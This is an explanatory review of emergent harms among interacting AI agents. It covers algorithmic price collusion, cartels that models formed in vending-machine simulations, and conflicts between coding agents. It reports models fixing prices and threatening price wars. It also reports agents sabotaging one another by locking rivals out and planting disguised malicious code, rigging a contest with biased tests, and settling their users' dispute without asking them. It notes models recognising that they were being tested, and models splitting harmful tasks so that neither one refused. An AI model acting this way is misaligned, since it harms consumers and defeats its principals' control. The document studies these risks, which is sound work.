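# Emergent harms from interacting AI agents and their delayed effects on society

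## Harms that come from interaction and not from a single agent

When many AI agents work in the same markets, software and institutions, they can do damage that none of them would do alone. Some of this damage is sudden, such as an overloaded computer system. Other damage builds up slowly, in small amounts spread across many places, and may eventually reduce people's influence over how a society runs.

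In this literature, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. If an airline uses an agent to rebook stranded passengers, and a passenger uses another agent to try to get one of the same seats, the airline and the passenger are both principals. The two agents may come from different companies and share no plan, but a seat taken by one is no longer available to the other. Agents whose actions affect one another form a multi-agent system, even if nobody designed it as one.

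*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) mostly uses the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but notes that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. Much of the real-world evidence comes from less autonomous and goal-directed systems, namely pricing programs and trading algorithms.

AI agents interact in ordinary settings. When two coding agents edit the same software project, a change by one can break what the other is building. In markets, programs react to each other's prices. In 2011, two simple bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until the asking price for a biology textbook reached $24 million. Hammond and colleagues mention an online forum where bots meant to liven up the discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the people. Agents can also affect each other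 through public websites without exchanging messages, as when one model writes a news article, another rewrites it, and a third trains on the result.

### A test for emergent harm

Emergent harm arises from the interaction of agents and does not appear when any one of them acts alone in the same setting. A harm is emergent if the setting stays within safe bounds when any single agent changes its behaviour and the rest carry on as usual, but exceeds those bounds when all the agents change theirs.

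Suppose twenty agents share a server that can handle 100 requests a second, and each agent sends 4 a second, for a total load of 80. If one agent doubles its rate, the load rises to 84, with no noticeable effect. If all twenty double, the load reaches 160 and the server fails. The server can handle five agents doubling, which brings the load to exactly 100, but it fails when a sixth brings the load to 104. Blaming the sixth agent would be odd, because it did the same thing as the other five and would have been harmless had it doubled first.

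The example also shows that the test's result depends on the baseline. "As usual" here means 4 requests per agent. On a day when five agents already send 8, one more doubling by any agent breaks the server, and the failure no longer counts as emergent although the agents are doing nothing new. The result also depends on someone having set the safe bound. An engineer can measure that number for a server, but it is not at all clear what the number would be for something like public trust in a welfare office.

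Other failures can bring down the same server. A failure caused by one faulty agent doesn't meet the first half of the test. If a bug makes one agent send 30 requests while the other nineteen send their usual total of 76, the load is 106, and switching off the faulty agent fixes the problem. An ordinary accident can happen without any change in the agents. If a cooling fan fails and capacity drops to 70, the normal load of 80 is too much.

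Misuse is harder to separate from harms that come from interaction, because it depends on what a person intended, not on how loads add up. If somebody orders all twenty agents to double their load in order to crash the server, the total is 160, the same as when twenty agents happen to double on the same morning. The difference is that in the first case somebody planned the failure before any agent acted.

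GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which people split a harmful job among agents, is a borderline case. It counts as misuse through several agents because the people who divided the job planned the whole from the start, and the agents' interaction only carried it out. A literal reading of the test might still include it if no agent's share would have done the harm by itself. The splitting also matters in practice, because a safeguard that inspects one agent's share at a time may find nothing to stop.

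Splitting a harmful task between models can make an attacker more likely to succeed. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues recount, Jones and colleagues (2024) paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests (Claude 3 Opus) with a weaker one whose safeguards no longer held (Llama 2 70B), and gave each the sub-tasks that suited it. When asked to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the pair 43%. The gap is large, but both models are old by now, so the percentages are no guide to present systems.

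Hammond and colleagues classify this result under security and treat it as a "mere accumulation" rather than as emergent, because they reserve "emergent" for behaviour of the whole that is not just its parts added together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, similarly defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that one cannot deduce or explain from the single components. The server example would not count as emergent under either definition, because 160 is just twenty times eight.

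The looser test seems better for harm. Requests add up linearly, but damage does not. There is none up to 100 requests, and beyond that the server goes down. An operator who checks the agents one by one will miss the danger, whether or not it counts as emergent in the philosophical sense. Darius and colleagues themselves cite a distinction by the computer scientist Rushby that allows for such cases. Safe components can make an unsafe system through an interaction that nobody anticipated, or through unanticipated behaviour along a known pathway. The overload is an example of the second.

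### Sorting harms by what the agents want

Hammond and colleagues drew up the most detailed classification of multi-agent risks, using a rule close to the test above. They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, such as the alignment problem (getting one system to act on its principal's values and preferences).

What remains they divide first into three failure modes, according to whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, and the authors stretch the word well beyond fighting: it covers any outcome that somebody could improve for one agent without making another worse off. Collusion is cooperation where it is unwelcome, as among sellers who are supposed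 to compete. (If one agent can only gain what another loses, there is nothing for them to cooperate on, so that case has no cooperation failure to name.)

The paper includes its own experiment on miscoordination, in which two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, were trained on different driving conventions. One learned the US rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A third model described the road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This was a small test with an old model, and the experimenters deliberately chose conflicting rules, so the 77.5% failure rate is not an estimate for real roads. The test does isolate the mechanism, because either rule works if everyone follows it and neither driver is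 faulty.

Conflict can be minor, as when an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. In a simple case of collusion, rival sellers' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

The authors then list seven risk factors, by which they mean mechanisms that can produce these failures largely regardless of what the agents want.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
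|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs to know | A buyer cannot trust the seller's word about a used car, and a sound car goes unsold |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their links alter the whole network | After eight AI rewrites of news articles, a model's correct answers about their facts fell from about 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of developers and users, favour bad traits | Developers keep the negotiating agents that beat their rivals, and aggression spreads |
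| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another and never settle | Automated bidders fail to reach their true values in an auction meant to reward honest bids |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or bind themselves too rigidly | The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was out of action |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | Narrow tools for planning, prediction and synthesis together design a dangerous chemical |
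| Multi-agent security | Many agents open new ways to attack and new things to attack | One doctored image passes harmful instructions from agent to agent through a network |

The paper acknowledges that these factors overlap. Private information might start a conflict, destabilising dynamics might escalate it, and a lack of trust might then keep anyone from settling it. The evidence is also uneven. Several of the examples involve no modern AI, and emergent agency is the only factor without a case study; the paper calls its own discussion of it quite speculative. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's own summary of the work from February 2025, judged that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, so the classification is meant as a guide to where to look for them.

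### Sorting harms by feedback

Darius and colleagues instead start by asking how the behaviour of a whole system affects its own parts. They take their answer from Fromm's 2005 typology of emergence.

Type I has no such feedback. The parts of a clock move its hands, but the hands don't affect the parts. Type II adds a loop between the whole and its members, and the paper's example is language models that train on text from the web. If people correct the models' errors, the web and the next models maintain their quality. If crawlers collect whatever they find, including made-up claims from earlier models, the next models get worse and put worse text back online. Type III has many loops, as on a social media platform where groups, ranking software and the owner all influence one another. Type IV is the appearance of entirely new systems, such as life or culture. The paper looks for risks only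 in types II and III.

Within type II, the scheme classes a system as stable if it has both reinforcing and restraining feedback, and unstable if it has only one of these. It is doubtful that a system with only restraining feedback is unstable, since a thermostat works this way and keeps a room at a steady temperature. The useful part of the scheme is the case of runaway reinforcement, where a system has reinforcing feedback and nothing to restrain it.

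The final list groups its seventeen risks under seven headings rather than by feedback type: communication, start-up, limit, exit, coalition-building, resource management and "complexification", which is when simple risks combine into complicated ones. Some of these overlap with the risks Hammond and colleagues describe, such as collusion and shared resources, but exit risk is an addition. Agents that come to distrust a system may leave it, and their departure can cause it to collapse.

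One of the study's two worked scenarios shows why it is useful to analyze feedback loops. An agent at a welfare office marks an applicant as high risk, perhaps wrongly. Agents at other offices pick up the mark and reach the same view, which looks like independent confirmation but comes from shared data and criteria. The offices then watch such applicants more closely and find more irregularities, which seems to justify the scrutiny. People learn to stay away, and the drop in applications looks like a drop in need. No single decision in this chain has to be outrageous. The scenario is hypothetical, extrapolated from older automated systems, including the Dutch risk-scoring system SyRI, rather than observed in interacting agents.

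The two schemes classify the overloaded server differently. For Hammond and colleagues, the classification depends on whose agents they are. If one company runs all twenty for one purpose, the crash is miscoordination, but if twenty customers run one each, it is a conflict over a shared resource. For Darius and colleagues, it depends on why the agents doubled their requests. If they resend a request whenever a reply is slow, the extra requests slow the server further and cause more resending, which is an unstable type II loop. If they all doubled their requests because it was nine o'clock, there is no loop, and the crash does not clearly fit any of the types Darius and colleagues study.

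Each scheme has a weakness. Sorting by goals is awkward when the agent is something like a pricing script, which has no real goal. Sorting by feedback ignores intent, so it doesn't distinguish an accidental overload from a deliberate one. Darius and colleagues also leave prevention for later work, whereas Hammond and colleagues propose research for every failure mode and risk factor.

The larger gap is in how these accounts treat time. Under feedback loops, Hammond and colleagues group the flash crash of 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with ecological disasters, which can take decades. Darius and colleagues say more about timing. Their start-up risks go back to early events in a system's life, their limit risks emerge "after a significant period of time", and one variety of type III combines short-term reinforcement with long-term restraint. But these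 categories give the order of events and not their duration, so a significant period could be an afternoon or a generation. How long a harm takes to appear determines what anyone can do about it. Operators can halt trading while prices are still falling, but they have no comparable chance to step in when a harm takes years to surface and each person's share is too small to complain about.

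## Collusion: agents that keep prices high without being told to

Rival sellers can keep prices high by agreeing on them. They can also do so without communicating, if each has learned that cutting its own price soon leads the others to cut theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it raises what buyers pay, just as an explicit agreement does.

Buyers don't want pricing agents to cooperate this way, but the agents' principals are the sellers, who may be happy with the result and so have little reason to look for collusion.

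### A repeated pricing game

Suppose four sellers offer the same product, and each unit costs them 10. In every round, 100 buyers arrive, each willing to pay up to 20 for one unit. They buy from the cheapest seller and split evenly if several tie for the lowest price. If all four sellers charge 20, each sells 25 units at a profit of 10 per unit, or 250 a round.

A single seller can earn much more for one round by charging 19.90. It then gets all 100 buyers and earns 990, while the others earn nothing. If the market lasted only one round, sellers would have the same reason to undercut each other at every price above 10, and competition would push the price down to about 10 and profits to about zero. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and they call prices above the competitive level supracompetitive.

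The calculation changes when sellers set prices repeatedly, because the others can respond to a price cut. Suppose each seller charges 20 as long as everyone has done so, and charges 10 forever once anyone has gone lower. A seller who undercuts then earns almost 1,000 once and nothing afterwards, while a seller who stays at 20 earns 250 every round as long as the others do too.

Which is better depends on how much a seller values later profits. Let *w* be the weight on the next round, so that with *w* = 0.9 a profit of 100 next round is worth 90 now, and the same profit a round later is worth 81. Staying at 20 is then worth

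250 + 250*w* + 250*w*² + … = 250 / (1 − *w*).

The high price lasts if this is at least 1,000, which means that *w* must be at least 0.75. With *n* sellers, each one's share is 1/*n* of the total profit and an undercutter takes nearly all of it, so the general condition is *w* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers need a weight of only 0.5, but eight need 0.875, which is why collusion is harder to keep up in a crowded market. (The sum also assumes that nobody knows which round is the last. In a known last round there is no future profit to lose, so everyone undercuts, and then the threat that protected the round before it is empty too.)

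The condition for a shared price to last does not depend on how high the price is. At a shared price of 15, a seller who keeps to it earns 125 and one who undercuts it earns almost 500, which is still a ratio of one to four. Any price between 10 and 20 can therefore last, but the calculation does not explain how sellers would settle on the same one without talking.

A high price is much harder to keep when rivals respond slowly to a price cut. If the others need *k* rounds to notice the cut, the undercutter collects almost 1,000 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 0.75. With a delay of ten rounds, *w* has to be about 0.97. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes makes a high price easier to keep, because it removes most of this delay and makes the rounds so short that the next one counts almost as much as the present one.

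### Programs that learn by trial and error

Until fairly recently, it was an open question whether software would find such a strategy without a programmer's help. In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested this with Q-learning, an old and simple learning method. A Q-learning program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It tries prices and corrects its estimates according to what it earns. Nobody tells it to cooperate with a rival or to punish one.

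The programs played a repeated Bertrand game and, given enough time, kept prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the programs' learned behavior as resembling a scheme of rewards and punishments. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and the punishment faded over several rounds. This is milder than charging 10 forever, but it discourages undercutting in the same way.

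The result showed that such collusion was possible, but many economists doubted it would happen in practice. As Fish and colleagues recount, the programs needed a long and costly training period, and a competitor could easily exploit them. The simulated market was also much simpler than a real one, where costs and demand change and new sellers enter while the programs are still learning.

### Petrol stations in Germany

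*Institutional AI* (2026) cites research from 2016 that found repricing programs were already widespread on Amazon's marketplace, so much of the competition there was between bots. Their widespread use alone doesn't show that they raised prices.

German petrol stations offered a better test, because pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how adopting the software affected the stations' margins (the gap between price and cost). They had no record of when each station adopted it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt breaks in the pricing patterns typical of such software. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became common.

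A before-and-after comparison could still mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local business is changing for other reasons. The study therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters as a stand-in for adoption by the station itself. A decision at headquarters makes each of its stations more likely to adopt, but it presumably doesn't depend on local conditions at any one station.

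Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. If the software had raised them in innocent ways, for instance by predicting demand better, they should also have risen at stations without rivals. In markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found that margins increased only if both had adopted the software. This closely matches the test for emergent harm, since one station's software did not raise margins by itself.

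In markets of two or three stations, margins rose by 30% if all competitors adopted algorithmic pricing, according to the marketing research institute MSI (2024) in its announcement of a talk by Daniel Ershov, who co-wrote the study. A margin is only a small part of the pump price. If a station keeps 8 cents a litre, a 30% increase adds 2.4 cents, which few drivers would notice.

The study is fairly strong evidence against the objection that algorithmic collusion exists only in simulations. Its evidence on the mechanism is weaker because the researchers observed prices but not the software. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have reacted so fast that undercutting was no longer profitable. Clark and Ershov, summarising the work, wrote only that adoption "may have softened competition".

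### Language models as sellers

The objection about slow learning is much weaker for large language models, which come already trained on a huge amount of text. A firm can give one a pricing job without first losing money while it experiments. Firms have begun to do so. Fish and colleagues mention Delta and Virgin Atlantic, which have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand trading platform.

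In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two sellers compete in the same kind of market Calvano and colleagues had used, with a separate language-model agent setting each seller's price. After every round, each agent saw all the prices and the demand for its own product, but it did not know the formula linking them. The researchers instructed each agent in everyday language to maximise long-term profit. They did not suggest colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents could not message each other.

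Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level and stayed there. How high they rose depended on the wording of the instructions. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were higher under the first, where profits were close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have made. A manager could easily choose either wording without thinking about competitors.

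The experimenters then tried to find out why the agents kept prices up. The agents wrote out their reasoning before choosing a price, and those given the first instruction wrote more about avoiding price wars. Because a model's written reasons may not be what produces its choice, the experimenters reset the simulation to an earlier point, replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another run that advised against a price war, and let the simulation continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. The agents' choices were also consistent with the reward-and-punishment pattern known from Q-learning, in which agents respond to a low price with low prices of their own for several rounds before the response fades. These findings make it hard to attribute the high prices to a failure to understand the market.

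Collusion is easiest with two sellers, and this was a simplified laboratory market. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results held with random noise, unequal demand, instructions to discount future profits, and sellers that use different kinds of pricing agent. They also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when the work began. These checks cover several ways real markets differ from the original set-up, but not haggling customers or new firms entering the market.

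Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) extends the evidence to larger groups, using a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. All the agents had the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

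Anthropic then removed all the direct channels. The agents could still see a public board listing everyone's prices, and they used it to match one another's prices to the penny. A public list makes it much easier for sellers to find a common price without talking, which was the unsolved problem in the pricing game above. Any seller can copy a listed price, and everyone sees at once if somebody goes lower. Anthropic also attributes the matching partly to the agents' similarity, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation.

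Matching prices do not prove collusion, because perfectly competitive sellers of identical goods would also end up at one price, equal to their cost. The size of the gap between the matched price and cost matters, but Anthropic does not report it or the number of runs. The evidence that the agents agreed on prices is much clearer, since they wrote down what they were agreeing to.

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them, which a regulator who looked only for identical prices would miss. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment from 2024 in which firms run by language models chose how much of several products to supply. Without communicating directly, the firms divided the market so that each concentrated on its own products.

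### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench is a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, during which the agent manages stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers. In the company's Arena version, several agents have machines at one location and can email each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, formed a cartel there.

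Anthropic later traced some of this kind of behaviour to training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting agents that try to take advantage of it. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out for Opus 4.8.

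The change had a clear financial cost. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times more money to fraudulent wholesalers than Opus 4.7 did. Opus 4.7 could also talk suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.8 that it had seen in the earlier models.

Accounts differ on whether the cartels went away. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists illegal cartels among the behaviours that disappeared once the training was gone. Andon Labs, which ran the tests, reported that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, only less often. In one run the model considered whether it might get reported for collusion, then went ahead and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. It also frequently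 emailed other agents to threaten a price war if they left the agreed price, which is the same punishment as in the repeated game.

Removing the training reduced the problem but did not solve it. This is unsurprising, because Fish and colleagues found that ordinary models set prices above the competitive level although their instructions did not suggest colluding or avoiding price wars. A profit-maximising seller has a reason to avoid price wars whether or not anyone has trained it to be tough.

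In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the next model, Claude Fable 5, did worse again, forming price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this big would come up about one time in ten even if both models had the same tendency to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which may explain part of the difference, but its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8 after Andon Labs adjusted for this.

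Fable 5 also competed in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. Only Fable 5 proposed cartels. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations and GPT-5.5 never did, although it had joined cartels in earlier Arena tests. One objection to collusion experiments is that they often use copies of one model, while sellers in real markets differ from one another. These runs show that different models can agree to collude, but a single model that refuses may be enough to undermine the agreement.

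Even an agreement that everybody accepts can be short-lived. Reece (2026), quoting a TechCrunch article, recounts a later Arena test in which the models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to charge no less than $2.15, then immediately set its own price at $2.14. If the three sellers split the customers evenly at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny earns 64 cents on all of them, which is almost three times as much until the others react.

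Opus 5, not Sol, broke the most truces over the whole test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* counts 11 by Opus 5, two by the GPT model and one by Kimi. Differences between sellers therefore seem to give buyers some protection, though it comes from the sellers' readiness to cheat each other. That protection would shrink if sellers became better at keeping promises or detecting cheating.

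Another weakness of the Arena as evidence about real shops is that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation, as Andon Labs notes, and in one run its reasoning was that the simulation allowed price coordination. An agent might behave better with real customers, but it might not, since Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it anyway.

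### Why competition law fits badly

Competition law mostly addresses collusion by prohibiting agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act makes it a crime for competitors to agree on a price, but a seller that decides by itself to match its rivals' public prices generally breaks no law. This distinction is practical because a court can order competitors to stop making deals but can hardly order a shop to ignore prices that every customer can see.

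This line is hard to apply to pricing agents. The emails between vending machine agents look much like an ordinary cartel, except that no person took part, and it is unclear who would be liable. In Anthropic's game, removing the private channel also removed the written agreement, but the agents kept matching prices. An investigator would find no agreement in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, only two firms that had each told a model to pursue long-term profit.

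Regulating the instructions instead would be difficult. The sentence that led to the highest prices was a reminder to focus on long-term profit, which is ordinary business advice. Banning it would be absurd, and a slightly different sentence might have the same effect.

Outsiders may not see the instructions anyway. Fish and colleagues quote 2023 advice from the law firm Winston & Strawn that companies should not publicly disclose any information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. Following this advice may be sensible for each client, but it makes the whole market harder to check.

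US officials are putting more weight on whether a company understands its own software. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues cite, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department told an antitrust conference that a company has no serious compliance programme if nobody understands how its pricing technology works. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he said. This makes ignorance a poor excuse, although a speech cannot make tacit collusion illegal.

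A company can gain that understanding by testing the agent in a simulated market, where it can have a rival cut its price and see whether the agent retaliates. It can then reset the market and repeat the run without the price cut, which nobody can do with a human manager. But the company doesn't know which agents its real competitors use, and a model may act differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. Someone also has to decide what the competitive price would have been, which is easy when every unit costs 10, but real sellers' costs differ and are usually private.

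The platforms where agents trade could also make collusion harder, for example by limiting how often sellers can change their prices. In the repeated game, this gives a seller who undercuts the others more time to profit before they respond. Hiding prices from competitors would also slow their response, but public prices let buyers find the cheapest seller. Platforms may not want to help, though. *Institutional AI* cites work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, again at the consumer's expense and without any agreement.

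## Conflict and wasted effort among agents that serve different people

People usually want agents that share a codebase, calendar or budget to cooperate, and the harm comes when the agents don't, whereas pricing agents harm buyers by cooperating. Even if each agent does what is best for its own principal at every step, all the principals can end up worse off than if their agents had held back.

### A game with two agents

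Suppose two people who share a software project each send an agent to change it, and the changes are incompatible. Each agent can either stop and ask a person what to do or fight, meaning it forces its own change through and undoes the other's. The table shows how many hours the person who sent an agent loses in each case.

| | The other agent asks | The other agent fights |
|---|---|---|
| **This agent asks** | 1 | 6 |
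| **This agent fights** | 0 | 4 |

Fighting saves an agent's principal one hour if the other agent asks and two hours if the other agent fights. Fighting is therefore the better choice either way, but if both agents follow this reasoning, each principal loses 4 hours instead of the 1 hour each would have lost if both agents had asked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed, so Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough to prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Making an agent more loyal would not make it less ready to fight, but giving some weight to the other principal's time might. Asking becomes the better choice in both columns once the agent values an hour of the other person's time at more than half an hour of its own principal's.

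An administrator can get the same result by penalizing agents that fight. If every agent that fights loses its access, and its principal needs 3 hours to get it back, the principal loses 3 hours instead of 0 when the other agent asks, and 7 instead of 4 when the other agent fights. Asking then takes less of the principal's time in both cases.

When one agent fights and the other asks, their principals lose a total of 6 hours, three times as much as if both agents had asked. Yet this doesn't count as conflict under the broad definition that Hammond and colleagues use, because every outcome in the table that is better for the loser is worse for the winner. A quick and complete takeover can therefore look like a settled dispute under this definition.

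### What repetition and communication change

The calculation changes if the same two agents keep meeting. Suppose both ask until one of them fights, and then both fight in every later round. If *w* is the weight on the next round, as it was for the sellers, an agent that always asks loses a total of 1 / (1 − *w*). An agent that fights from the start loses nothing in the first round and 4 in every later one, for a total of 4*w* / (1 − *w*). Asking is at least as good if *w* is 0.25 or more, which is a much easier condition to meet than the 0.5 that two sellers need to keep a price high. If *w* is at least one third, the threat of even a single round of retaliation is enough, with both agents going back to asking afterward.

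This only works if the agents recognise each other and remember what happened. Many agents start each job afresh, and Anthropic points out that they have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Repeated interaction can also make things worse, because retaliation can spread. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution over many rounds. Even the most advanced models of the time prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. In such settings, when one agent takes too much, others often respond by taking more themselves.

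Communication does little in a single round of the game, because each agent can promise to ask and still save its principal time by breaking the promise. Over many rounds, messages can help agents explain an accident or agree on who goes first, but they may not. When Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards.

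Messages are far more useful when agents share a goal. The two drivers trained on opposite traffic rules were a case of miscoordination, because neither had anything to gain from blocking the emergency vehicle. If one driver had announced that it was going right, the other would have had good reason to believe it and could have done the same.

For this reason, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where agents have no time to communicate or doing so would take too many resources. But they warn that conflict may get worse as agents become more capable, because it comes from the agents' goals.

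### Three agents and one codebase

In August 2026, Anthropic tested agents with conflicting goals in an experiment inspired by behaviour it had seen in deployment. It asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, but assigned each copy a different programming language. The agents didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

Every model tested resorted to sabotage. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although the others were only following their own instructions. They locked each other out of the system, set up automated tools that kept shutting down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

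The models differed much more in how the conflicts ended. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. In some runs, all but one of the agents gave up.

The 98% figure describes only how each run ended, so it doesn't measure restraint. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards. In some runs, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout, and the group agreed on a truce. On a live service, customers could have lost access during the lockout.

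The two-agent game helps explain why greater capability did not by itself bring restraint. A weak agent that starts a fight will probably get stuck in it and lose its principal 4 hours. A more capable agent may be able to lock the others out before they can respond, which brings its principal's lost time close to zero. Capability therefore makes fighting more attractive unless something else holds the agent back. Anthropic suspects that successful coordination depends on whether a model considers how others see the situation and whether it has the judgment to stop and defer to a person. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider how others saw the situation, and they escalated the most. A Mythos Preview agent did consider the others, noting that revoking their access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it weighed this against the prospect of an endless fight that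 would make the service unusable.

Some truces were also better than others. In many runs, the agents apologised in written notes, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. This is roughly the "both ask" outcome in the game, but it came hours late. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the agents settled a disagreement between people without asking them.

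The experiment is good evidence that current agents with broad permissions can escalate an innocent clash into sabotage, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens. All 120 episodes repeat one dispute, in which no compromise could satisfy all three instructions and the agents had enough control over the machine to lock each other out. Narrower permissions would prevent much of the sabotage. Anthropic also doesn't report how common the behaviour was in the deployments that inspired the test.

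### Avoiding conflict by not working together

Agents can also avoid interfering with each other so thoroughly that they hardly work together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game, with a forum and a shared code repository. All the agents in a group had the same assignment, so any failure to cooperate was miscoordination rather than a conflict of goals.

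The two measures were the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the common version of the game, and the share of code in an agent's files that came from other agents. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged. Nobody sabotaged anything, but the agents wasted effort because they often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them.

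Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared work. Counting only clashes would have made all three look good at teamwork.

Dividing up the work is often sensible, and it does no harm in tasks like Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities, while separate agents that each searched an assigned area found 21. The group used about four times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and could search more widely, but the two approaches were about equally efficient in the areas they both covered. An agent that misses a vulnerability doesn't spoil the other agents' searches, whereas one agent's change to a game can break another agent's change.

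More cooperation might not have produced a better game. All the games were bad, including those by Sonnet 5. Their controls were confusing and their speed did not suit human players. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic attributes the poor quality partly to the models' poor taste, which coordination would not fix. The experiment therefore supports a narrow claim about how agents divide work, but does not show that working separately made the games bad.

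### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures what users lose when each has their own agent, by comparing these separate agents with a single agent doing the same job for everyone. The comparison covered four simulated settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each setting, several users wanted something from a resource that could not satisfy them all. The single agent, called a coordinator, received every user's request. The researchers tested the separate agents both with and without messages between them.

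The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the teams could send messages. The clinic figures are for cases in which the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

| Setting | Shared resource | Coordinator | One agent per user | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Credit for running AI jobs overnight | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent with no jobs of its own |
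| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 85% success | 70% success | Stricter instructions on booking |
| Group orders and trips | One food cart or booking | Met a user's special request about twice as often | About half as often | No checkout until the agent had read its messages |

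The fixes differ because the failures have different causes. In the research budget task, 4 to 16 users had jobs of varying importance. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. Someone had to decide what to leave out, but in large teams most agents did nothing. On average, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents acted in teams of four and 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total. A lead agent that directed the others improved results at every team size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator with four or eight users, though not with sixteen.

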